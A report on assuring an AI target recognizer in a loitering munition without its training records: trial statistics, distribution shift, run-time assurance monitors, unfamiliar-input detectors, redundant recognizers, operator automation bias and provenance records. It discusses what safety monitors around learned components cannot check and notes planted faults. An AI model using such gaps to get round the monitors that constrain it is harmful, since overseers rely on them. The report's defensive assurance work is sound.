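A program office that cannot get the research group's records can still test the munition's recognizer as a sealed box, observing only its inputs and outputs. Soldiers depend on what a weapon does, and a training record does not change whether it hits the tank or the tractor. Armed forces already trust people on this basis. For example, a pilot qualifies by flying with an examiner, who cannot inspect how the pilot's brain learned to land.

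### What a sealed-box test can show

A list of training images can be a poor guide to performance. In *SULAND v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 landmine detectors on the same photographs from Italy and tested them on photographs from the United States. They scored each detector by average precision, which drops when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. Scores on the American photographs ranged from 18.7 to 79.9 out of 100. Someone who had seen only the Italian photographs could not have predicted which detectors would do well. Fuller records might have offered hints, since the detectors differed in design and some started from different base models, but the test measured their performance on the American photographs directly.

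With new images, testers can also rule out overlap with the training data without seeing those data. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public models on 3,316 frames from military recordings made in France and Norway. The recordings had not been released, so no public model could have learned from them. The best model scored 29.3 out of 100 at finding people and vehicles. Some of the shortfall came from boxes drawn around tanks that left out the gun barrel, which may not matter in combat. Even so, the results were enough to show, without any training records, that these models were not ready for military use.

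A few trials can be enough to reject a weapon, but accepting one takes many more. FlightGlobal reported that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks radars, succeeded in fiscal 2025.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the recognizer fails each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial does not affect another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a recognizer failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

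n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages, and treats it as a rule of thumb because it assumes that every trial is equally hard.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $3.24 million a shot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $94 million |
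| 1% | 299 | $969 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $9.7 billion |

The price is what the Air Force paid for each Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Shoots Four LRASMs in ‘Graduation Exercise’*. The Air Force bought 27 that year, too few for even the tests in the first row. The tests in the second row would use up more than half of the 549 it planned to buy over the following five years. A small loitering munition costs far less. At an invented price of $50,000 each, the munitions needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about $15 million, which a large program might accept.

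A single failure raises the requirement from 29 trials to 46, or from 299 to 473. The no-failure rule also makes it hard for good weapons to pass. A recognizer that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted 1%, has a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to plan a test that limits the chances of passing a bad system and of failing a good one. Giving this recognizer an 80% chance of passing would, by that kind of calculation, take nearly 2,000 trials, with a few failures allowed.

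Real programs fire far fewer missiles. Like the invented munition, the LRASM uses its own sensors to find and identify a target, though it is unclear whether any of that behavior comes from training. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reports that the Navy fired a salvo of four LRASMs at a moving target in March 2024 and one more missile that July, all in benign conditions. Even if all five shots succeeded, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The Navy had already fielded this version in November 2023, before dedicated operational testing began, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* reported in June 2026 that the testing was still under way.

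*Soldiers Complete Successful Flight Test Series* (Ames, 2025) reports that the Army fired eight final qualification shots of its Precision Strike Missile and then four more in operational testing. Twelve straight successes would rule out only failure rates above 22%. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* recommends more resources so that the Army can complete reliability testing "with statistical confidence." An older missile, the JASSM-ER, succeeded in 20 of 21 flights, according to figures its maker, Lockheed Martin, gave in Defense Daily. That record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21%.

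Testers can collect thousands of results from a recognizer without firing a munition, by flying its camera over a range on an ordinary aircraft or feeding it recorded images. But many of those results will be near copies of one another. The 3,316 military frames that Liezenga and colleagues used came from only 80 videos, and a recognizer that gets one frame of a parked tank right will probably get the next one right too. Firing more munitions does not solve this. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that engineers usually test several units of a physical product, whereas in computer vision there is one model to test under different image conditions. If the army fired 29 munitions at the same tank in the same field, it would test the motor 29 times but the recognizer little more than once.

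### When the trials do not resemble the war

The formula holds only if testers draw their trials from the mix of conditions the weapon will meet in use, which reliability engineers call its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that testing on a different mix can bias the estimate.

Suppose the invented recognizer errs in 1% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of scenes are unfamiliar, it errs in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95% of all scenes. Then the enemy notices that tanks on roads survive more often and starts parking more of them there. Once half the scenes are unfamiliar, the recognizer errs in 20.5% of all scenes. Testers who used the first mix could truthfully have reported a failure rate below 10%, but the actual rate would now be more than twice that limit.

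A tester who knows the training data can identify which scenes are unfamiliar. Six trials in those scenes would have a 95% chance of producing at least one error. Without that knowledge, a tester drawing scenes at random from the first mix would need 149 trials for the same chance of seeing an error in an unfamiliar scene, and might then dismiss the error as bad luck.

A sealed-box tester can partly make up for not knowing the training by dividing the battlefield into kinds of scene and testing each one. Six trials of each of 20 kinds would take 120 trials, which is easy with recorded images but expensive with missiles. This method can reveal a failure in a particular kind of scene, such as a tank on a road, only if someone thought to include it in the list.

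Some harmful changes involve only familiar scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as the different roads and weather an American car meets in Britain, from changes in how often each label occurs. Suppose the recognizer finds 80% of tanks and labels 1% of tractors as tanks. On a range with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its "tank" labels are right. In farmland with 100 tractors for every tank, only 44% are, even if every vehicle looks exactly like the ones in the training images. To predict this drop, the tester needs to know the ratio of tanks to tractors on the battlefield, and training records would not help.

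### How much accuracy recognizers lose

A well-known early example came from the Air Force in 2021. An experimental recognizer worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its answers, so an operator who relied on it would have had no warning of the errors. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

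*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examines the cause of such losses using *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on vehicles in two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, identified 96.8% of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya then trained a network on images with the background blanked out, and it identified 30.8% in the new scenes. The background therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it had another cause.

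Shaya also trained networks on images with the vehicle blanked out. On the standard test, where the training and test images come from the same scenes, they still named the right vehicle 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. A second network, built on a base model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored within a point of the first on complete images but about four points higher on the background-only images. An integrator choosing between the two base models would see nearly equal scores on the standard test, although one may pick up misleading clues more readily. Repeating this check requires the training images, because the networks must be trained on altered versions of them.

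The results for viewing angle are the best evidence that knowing the training data is useful. Shaya held the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy fell from 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A tester who knew the training angles could have predicted this drop before running any trials.

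Gaps in the training data can also be hard to detect from outside. In another experiment, 30 types of vehicle had training images at the test angle and ten did not. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 68.6% on the 30 and 9.0% on the ten, and the network misidentified nearly 90% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. Testers who tried only the 30 would have concluded that the network could handle the angle. Shaya used civilian vehicles and mainly one network design, so the exact percentages may not apply to tanks.

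The landmine experiment shows that a buyer who chooses a detector by its score on familiar images can get one that does much worse on unfamiliar ones. The detector with the best score on Italian photographs fell from 90.8 to 47.0 on American ones, while another fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. The RT-DETR family of detectors did best on the French and Norwegian military frames but had the two lowest scores on the American landmines, so a good result in one setting did not predict a good result in the other. The labels on test images also need checking. Lekhak and colleagues found that the original labels on the American images had the two types of mine swapped, and correcting them raised one family's average score by about 25 points.

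Visible changes in the data do not always make a model perform much worse. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that listens for drones. The model's internal representations of recordings from a second microphone were clearly different, but the analysis suggested that this should not significantly affect performance in that scenario. Testers can use the training data to decide where to look for a fault, but they still have to run the trial to find out whether it is there.

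### Getting more from each trial

Live testing across every combat scenario is "simply not feasible," according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which recommends simulation and designed experiments to compensate. In a simulator, testers can put the invented recognizer through thousands of scenes that are rare or would be dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a column of tanks in a burning town. But simulated images differ from real ones. The recognizer might fail on a simulated tank because of how the simulator draws shadows, or succeed because every simulated tank has the same clean outline.

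Testers therefore have to check the simulator against reality. They could stage 40 real scenes, build the same 40 in the simulator, and see whether the recognizer makes mistakes on the same ones. Agreement would justify some trust in the simulator's results for similar scenes that nobody staged, but much less for very different ones. The LRASM program had this difficulty in fiscal 2024, when the Navy relied on simulation for the harder conditions but had live shots only from benign ones. DOT&E asked for more realistic live tests partly to provide better data for checking the simulations.

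A designed experiment varies several conditions at once in a pattern that lets testers separate their effects. Suppose the munition's testers care about five conditions with two settings each: snow or bare ground, a steep or shallow dive, road or field, a camouflage net or none, and smoke or clear air. These make 32 combinations, but a well-chosen 16 are enough to estimate the effect of each condition and of each pair, as long as effects that depend on three or more conditions together are small. Testers would repeat each combination several times, because a single hit or miss is weak evidence. In the 2021 case, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so testers could not tell from the result which change caused the problem.

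Coverage measures show testers what they have not yet tried. For a recognizer, testers can count combinations of conditions instead of lines of code. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations but only 90 pairs of settings, and fewer than 20 scenes can include every pair. Those scenes would reveal a failure that occurs whenever snow and a camouflage net appear together, but would miss one that also required a low sun, or one caused by a condition nobody listed. There is no agreed passing percentage for coverage yet, and in 2023 defining adequate testing for AI was still one of DOT&E's research priorities (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*).

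All three methods can be used on a component whose internals and training are unknown, but they work better when the tester has the training data. For example, a tester who knows that the training set contains no steep dives can simulate more of them and include dive angle in the experiment.

### After retraining

A trial result applies only to the version of the recognizer that was tested. If the subcontractor retrains the recognizer after 299 trials without a failure, those trials do not show that the new version fails less than 1% of the time. Testers usually address this with regression testing, which repeats the old tests on the new version.

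Liezenga and colleagues give an example of what such tests have to catch. They further trained public models on civilian drone photographs of Chinese cities. One model's average precision on military images taken from the air rose from 13.3 to 18.8, while its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.7 to 10.6. Another model gained almost ten points on the air images and lost eight on the ground images, but its overall score barely changed, from 27.1 to 26.7. A regression test based only on the overall score would have passed it. All the air images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so location may explain part of the difference.

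The testers of the invented munition should therefore compare versions condition by condition and image by image. For example, the old and new versions might each make 20 errors on 2,000 images. If 15 of the new version's errors are on images the old one got right, and 12 of those 15 show tanks in sand, the new version has a problem with tanks in sand that the error totals don't show.

Regression testing can restore most of the evidence that came from recorded images, because a computer can rerun thousands of them in hours. Replacing the evidence from live shots costs more. Results for the motor and the warhead remain valid if those parts have not changed, but the army would still need some new flights to check that the recognizer works with the rest of the weapon, particularly if the new version is slower. There appears to be no published measurement of how much confidence in a real weapon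 can be recovered by combining regression tests, earlier results and new flights.

Test images also become less useful each time the subcontractor sees the results. If it keeps the model versions that score well on the same 2,000 images, the score will rise faster than performance in the field. The program office can slow this by keeping the images secret and replacing some of them each year.

An army can't solve this problem by stopping retraining. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, including Army researchers, adapted vehicle detectors to new regions and improved average precision by 4–23% over detectors trained only on the original region. An army that refused such updates to preserve its test results would understand its recognizer better, but the recognizer would work less well in the new region.

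### Where testing alone is enough

Sealed-box testing alone can support a use when trials are cheap, the conditions are few and stable, and the tolerable failure rate is fairly high. A recognizer that points out vehicles to an analyst might qualify if the analyst has time to check its results against a separate source. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argued for narrow uses in which people still have a good sense of what the results should look like. Some weapons may also qualify. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged," though this was an opinion offered without measurements.

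For the munition's autonomous mode near a village, however, an army that will accept only one wrong attack in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent, error-free trials in scenes that resemble the village, and an enemy can change those scenes within weeks. A deliberately planted fault would be even harder to find by chance. Training records would show which conditions to test first and which to exclude from the weapon's approved uses, but they would not replace the missing trials. If the program office has neither the trials nor the records, it has little basis for approving that mode.

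Records from the field could show how well test results predict performance in war. For each use, the army would need to save the image, the recognizer's output, the model version, the conditions and what the object really was, which is the hardest to establish. Software can estimate accuracy without knowing what the object was, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a common type of method tends to overestimate performance when conditions change. The army should have people check a random sample of images, including some in which the recognizer detected nothing, because otherwise the tanks it missed would never appear in the record.

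With such records, the department could directly measure how much training data helps testers. It could give two test teams the same recognizer and the same number of trials, but show the training data to only one of them. Each team would predict the error rate in a dozen conditions, and the department would later compare the predictions with the error rates in use. If the two teams did equally well across several weapons, program offices could stop paying for training data as an aid to testing. If the team with the data did much better, program offices would know how much less accurate the predictions are when they buy a recognizer without its training data.

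## Whether limits built around a model can replace trust in it

An integrator that cannot inspect the munition's recognizer, and cannot pay for thousands of trials, can still limit the damage from the recognizer's mistakes. The usual method is run-time assurance, in which conventional software monitors a learned component and overrides it when it exceeds set limits. Engineers then have to show that a small, readable program works, but don't have to explain the learned component. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component "may still contain surprises" but that the structure around it keeps them from affecting safety.

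### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Suppose the munition must stay inside a box five kilometers on a side. Run-time assurance would work as follows:

1. A monitor reads the munition's position many times a second and compares its distance from the boundary with a threshold.
2. While the munition is far enough inside, a switch passes on the steering commands that follow from the recognizer's choice of target. When the munition crosses the threshold, the switch disconnects those commands and connects a backup.
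3. The backup turns the munition around and flies it in a circle near the middle of the box. The monitor may later return control to the normal software.

The monitor has to act before the munition reaches the boundary. If the munition flies at 40 meters per second, the system takes one second to react, the turn takes another 100 meters, and the position reading may be off by 20 meters, then the threshold must lie at least 160 meters inside the boundary. That margin puts about 12% of the box out of use.

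The main standard for this arrangement is F3269, which the standards body ASTM issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. It is voluntary and was written with civilian drones in mind, though a military program could adopt it by contract. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, lists among its uses components with "no pedigree" and components whose source code or engineering records are unavailable, which describes the bought-in recognizer well. ASTM also intends the method to let a developer update the untrusted component after certification with less new approval work. That would help with retraining, because the monitor and the backup stay the same when the parameters change.

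The standard sets strict requirements for everything except the untrusted component. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance as the function they protect against. Engineers can meet that requirement with methods such as DO-178C because these parts are ordinary code written by people. In every condition where the untrusted component will operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehavior and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation in that condition.

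The Department of Defense recommends run-time assurance in its September 2025 guidebook, partly because testers can try riskier behavior when a "wrapper" will step in. It also warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define and to check in real time, and that the wrapper itself needs verification and validation.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned software inside such limits began in December 2022 on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. Four outside organizations, including Shield AI, supplied the software, according to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the program.

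The school left the aircraft's existing safety system in place. The Air Current reports that this system, proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test had therefore been "low risk," meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. The system did not depend on how any of the four organizations had trained its software.

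The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Officials classified the outcome of the fights and do not appear to have published the number of automatic trips.

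Training also contributed to the good safety record. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the developers added them before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team also trained and tested the software to comply with requirements for collision avoidance, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). An integrator that buys a finished model may be unable to reproduce this training, even though it can copy the safety trips.

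An uncrewed weapon has no safety pilot to take over after a trip. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system on the X-62A that keeps flying by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup, a level 180-degree turn, began now, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. When the margin is wide, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1, which gives the backup full control.

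In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break a system's limits on altitude, position and g-force at 14 test points. The altitude and position limits held throughout, including in a test where the pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the system's simplified model assumes. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The mathematical guarantee depends on how accurately the system models the aircraft, and these flights tested it against a human pilot, not a machine-learning model. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), tested related limits around a neural network, but in a simulation of the X-62A.

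Work on the aircraft has since moved closer to what the uncrewed fighters will do. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI software used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel program in which the school installed a third party's autonomous agent and tested stricter safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The school's position there was close to an integrator's, but the Air Force's account does not report how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

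### What a monitor cannot check

Altitude, position and g-force are quantities that instruments can measure. Whether a vehicle is an ambulance is not.

Self-driving cars show when limits built around a model can replace trust in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier safety monitor that uses laser ranging and no machine learning. The monitor is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and its settings. An obstacle must therefore be taller to guarantee detection from farther away. If the car's learned software misses something large in its path, the monitor stops the car. This works because a car should stop for any large obstacle, whether it is a pedestrian or a concrete post, so the monitor can detect obstacles without classifying them.

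A weapon has to hit some objects and spare others. Suppose a munition's recognizer labels an ambulance as a military truck. The munition is within its permitted area, altitude and hours, so the monitor does not intervene. To prevent the attack, the monitor would have to recognize ambulances. If engineers could write a simple, verifiable program that did this, they would have much less need for the recognizer.

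Partial checks are possible. A rangefinder could measure a vehicle's length and rule out a motorcycle, but an ambulance may be as long as a military truck. Software could search the image for a red cross and block the attack if it found one. But mud or a bad viewing angle could hide the emblem, so failing to find it would not show that the vehicle was a legitimate target.

The backup action can also be unavailable or unsafe. The munition can usually abort its attack, but only until it has dived too far to pull out. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, describes the purpose of run-time assurance as constraining a learned controller's authority, not making the controller fully verifiable. For the munition, that authority includes the choice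 of target, which carries most of the remaining risk.

### Limits on area and time

A limit on where the munition may attack can still prevent many wrong attacks, because it changes which objects the recognizer has to classify. In the earlier farmland example, most of the "tank" labels were wrong because tractors far outnumbered tanks. If the commander confines the munition to desert with few tractors, the recognizer is no better at telling tractors from tanks, but it has far fewer tractors to mislabel.

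This benefit depends on knowing what is inside the boundary. A surveillance flight may show an empty desert at noon, and a convoy of refugees may cross it at three. A time limit helps by ending the attack before the information becomes too old, but the monitor that checks the time cannot check whether the noon report is still true. An enemy may also jam or fake the munition's satellite navigation. ASTM's method therefore includes a component that compares inputs for consistency, and a cautious design would stop the attack if the munition's position sources disagreed.

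Monitors can also check a plan before the machine carries it out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends run-time checks beyond immediate hazards such as collisions. The added checks cover whether a command will keep a vehicle out of restricted regions and leave it enough budget to finish its mission. A similar monitor could reject any target if the munition's approach path would cross a no-strike area, or if the distance would leave it too little battery to break off the attack.

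### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to stop the munition from attacking when the scene is unlike those the recognizer was trained on. A common kind of detector takes the numbers that the recognizer computes internally for each image and measures how far they are from the numbers for known images. If the distance exceeds a chosen limit, the munition treats the image as unfamiliar and does not attack.

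In the earlier example, the recognizer errs in 1% of familiar scenes and 40% of unfamiliar ones, or 20.5% overall when half are unfamiliar. If a detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar scenes and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones, the error rate in the remaining scenes falls to about 7.8%, but the munition holds off in 42.5% of all scenes. These figures are illustrative and assume that, within each kind of scene, the detector is no more likely to flag the scenes the recognizer gets wrong.

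A detector of unfamiliar inputs will not flag a tractor that looks exactly like the tractors in the training images, even if the recognizer mislabels it. The recognizer's own score is a poor substitute for a detector, as the Air Force learned from its overconfident recognizer in 2021. Bansal and colleagues note that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can flag doubtful outputs but do not provide firm guarantees. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can therefore reduce errors, but it cannot replace a verified monitor.

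If the subcontractor keeps the training images, the integrator lacks the known images that the detector needs for comparison. The integrator could use images from its own trials instead. The detector would then flag scenes unlike those tested, which may be more useful than flagging scenes unlike the training images, because it would help keep the munition within conditions for which there is evidence.

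### A second recognizer that must agree

The integrator could also buy a second recognizer and allow an attack only when both give the same label. Suppose the first errs in 3% of cases. If the second catches 80% of those errors, errors go uncaught in 0.6% of cases. But two recognizers built from the same public base model might make many of the same mistakes. If the second catches only 20% of the first one's errors, errors go uncaught in 2.4% of cases. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is large enough to decide whether the second recognizer is worth buying.

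An engineer who assumed that the two recognizers failed independently, each 3% of the time, would calculate that they fail together 0.09% of the time. In the second case, that estimate would be too low by a factor of about 27.

The nuclear industry has faced the same problem. According to *GURU* (2026), operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that software faults shared by identical copies are the main cause of simultaneous failures, and the established defense is to design the copies differently. Bansal and colleagues also favor different algorithms or kinds of sensor over duplicates. For the munition, that might mean pairing the camera's recognizer with one that uses radar, built by another company from another base model. The integrator needs to know where each model came from to be sure that the base models differ. Even different base models would not help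 if both companies trained on the same government images, with the same misleading backgrounds.

Testers can measure how much the two recognizers' errors overlap. Suppose they run both on 2,000 labeled images and the first gets 60 wrong. They then count how many of those 60 the second gets right. A count of 48 would support the hopeful case and a count of 12 the pessimistic one, though only for scenes like those in the images.

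Requiring agreement also costs targets. If each recognizer finds 80% of tanks and they miss different ones at random, both find only 64%.

### Confirmation by an operator

A person can often recognize an ambulance, so operator confirmation addresses the problem that a simple monitor cannot. It also provides some of the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 calls for. Its value depends on how often the operator rejects a wrong recommendation.

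People often accept wrong advice from machines. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. If the munition's operators did the same, their review would reduce a 3% error rate only to 2%. The experiment suggests a risk, but it can't predict how often operators would make this mistake, because they are trained soldiers and would be looking at vehicles rather than reading instruments.

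Similar failures have happened in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software.

Some evidence suggests that better training and interfaces can reduce this tendency. Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that training people about the problem reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events that the aid did not report. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. In a small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly. An interface could also prompt the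 munition's operator to name the vehicle before it displays the recognizer's label, or show a picture from a second sensor.

The program office can test its own design in an exercise. Testers could insert 100 wrong boxes among 3,000 correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operators reject. They should use realistic time pressure, because an operator with two seconds may do much worse than one with a minute. The safety team could use the measured rejection rate when deciding whether the operator counts as an independent safeguard.

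Some fights leave no time for human confirmation. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said of air combat in December 2023, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," according to DefenseScoop. Software reacts far faster than pilots, who need a few tenths of a second. A loitering munition, however, can circle while its operator looks again, unless the enemy has jammed the link between them.

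### Weapons that suit confinement

These limits work best where an error in recognition does little harm, or where a measurable quantity separates permitted behavior from forbidden behavior.

| Weapon or tool | What software can check | What still depends on recognition or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control of an uncrewed fighter | Altitude, g-force, boundaries, distance from known aircraft | Little, as long as a person chooses the targets |
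| Weapon that attacks radars | Signal frequency and pattern, area, time | Whether civilians are near the radar |
| Loitering munition over empty desert | Area, time, ability to break off | Whether a vehicle is a tank, though few civilians are at risk |
| Loitering munition near a village | The same | Whether a vehicle is an ambulance or a tractor, and who is beside it |
| Language model that proposes targets | Whether coordinates fall on a no-strike list | Whether an unlisted building is a military target |

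A program office can therefore accept flight software from an outside developer while knowing much less about how it was trained than it would need to know for a recognizer that chooses targets. For the munition, it could use what the Department of Defense calls task-based certification, which approves an autonomous system for specific tasks and adds more as evidence accumulates. The first approval might cover the autonomous mode in a surveyed desert area for 30 minutes at a time. Near the village, the office could require that an operator confirm targets, and that tests measure how often operators reject wrong ones, until it had better evidence about the recognizer.

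## What an integrator can learn about a model's origins

Other companies may already have some of the evidence that the munition's integrator lacks. Provenance is the record of where a model, its training data and its base model came from, and who changed them. With a good record, the integrator could suggest scenes for the testers to try and check that the recognizer in each munition is the one they tested.

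### What a full record would contain

With a full record, an engineer who had never met the subcontractor could train the recognizer again and get nearly the same model. For the munition, the record would include:

- the source of every training image, with its date, place and sensor, and the reason for leaving out any image the subcontractor rejected
- the labels, the instructions to the people who drew them, and any later corrections
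- the name and exact version of the base model, with the same details about the photographs behind it
- the training program, its settings, and the starting number (the seed) for its random choices
- a log of every later change, including retraining and any compression to fit the munition's small computer
- a digital signature on each version of the file

The best way to check a record of a model's training is to repeat the training. The subcontractor used only several thousand military images, so the government could probably rerun that stage within days on one well-equipped machine. The new parameters would not match exactly, because chips that do many sums at once can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. But the original and retrained recognizers should score about the same and share many of their mistakes, and a large difference would suggest that the record is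 wrong or incomplete. Rerunning the research group's training on millions of photographs would take far more computing, and nobody outside the group could do it without those photographs.

### Cards, bills of materials and signatures

Suppliers usually deliver much less than this. The model card, which the department's testing manual requires, consists of the developer's own statements about the model. A tester can check the advertised accuracy by running the model on new images, but cannot learn from the card how many earlier versions failed.

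An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets used to build a system. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, now have fields for both. If someone found a fault in a public base model, a program office with such lists could search them for every weapon that contains the model. But the lists include only what suppliers know and choose to enter, and a supplier could describe the data behind a base model simply as "public photographs."

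A subcontractor can sign a model file so that the integrator can check whether it has been changed. The subcontractor runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one parameter. It then signs the string with a secret key. The integrator computes the string again from the file it received and checks the signature with the subcontractor's public key. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since someone with the secret key signed it. It does not show that the model was trained well, or that no insider corrupted it before signing.

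If the integrator compresses the recognizer after the flight tests, the munition carries a different file from the one tested. The testers should therefore sign the exact file they tested, and the integrator should configure the munition's computer to load only that file.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What the developer says the model is for and where it fails | Whether those statements are true and complete |
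| AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier says it used, and which weapons share them | Components the supplier did not know about, and the quality of the data |
| Signature | That the file has not changed since signing | That the model is accurate, or that the developer trained it honestly |
| Repeated training | That the stated data and code produce a model like the delivered one | That the data and the base model are free of tampering |

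### Where the record breaks

The integrator would start with the subcontractor, which can list the government's images, name the base model and sign its file. The integrator can verify some of this easily. If an expert checks 299 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. The integrator can also compare the base model's hash with the research group's published hash, if there is one.

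The next gap comes from the subcontractor's own suppliers. The subcontractor may have paid a labeling company to draw the boxes and bought synthetic images of snow-covered tanks from another firm. The labeling company may have used its own software to draft each box for people to correct. In that case, another model that nobody has listed has influenced the labels.

Trade secrets cause further gaps. A developer's choice of images and its record of failed versions may make its recognizer better than a rival's, and the integrator asking for this information may be that rival, as in the Air Force's program for uncrewed fighters.

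Secrecy can also keep information from the developer. If the best images of enemy tanks are classified, engineers without clearances may not see them. The government could run the last stage of training itself in a secure building, but then the subcontractor's engineers could not study the images the recognizer got wrong. The record would also have classified and unclassified parts, and perhaps nobody who understood the model well could read both.

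The record mostly ends at the research group. People often call a model like the group's "open," a word that covers very different amounts of disclosure. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, defined two kinds of open model in a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an open-weight model has public parameters but no public training code or data. For a fully open model, anyone can also inspect the code and the training, validation and test data. The munition's base model is only open-weight. The clause applies to language models, not weapons, and GSA does not require contractors to pass its rules on the origin of open components down to their subcontractors.

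The Department of Defense has noticed the same loss of information when buying language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 20 memo in which the department noted that sources closer to the original developer can generally provide more information. The memo was about checking models for political neutrality, but the point applies equally to a vehicle recognizer.

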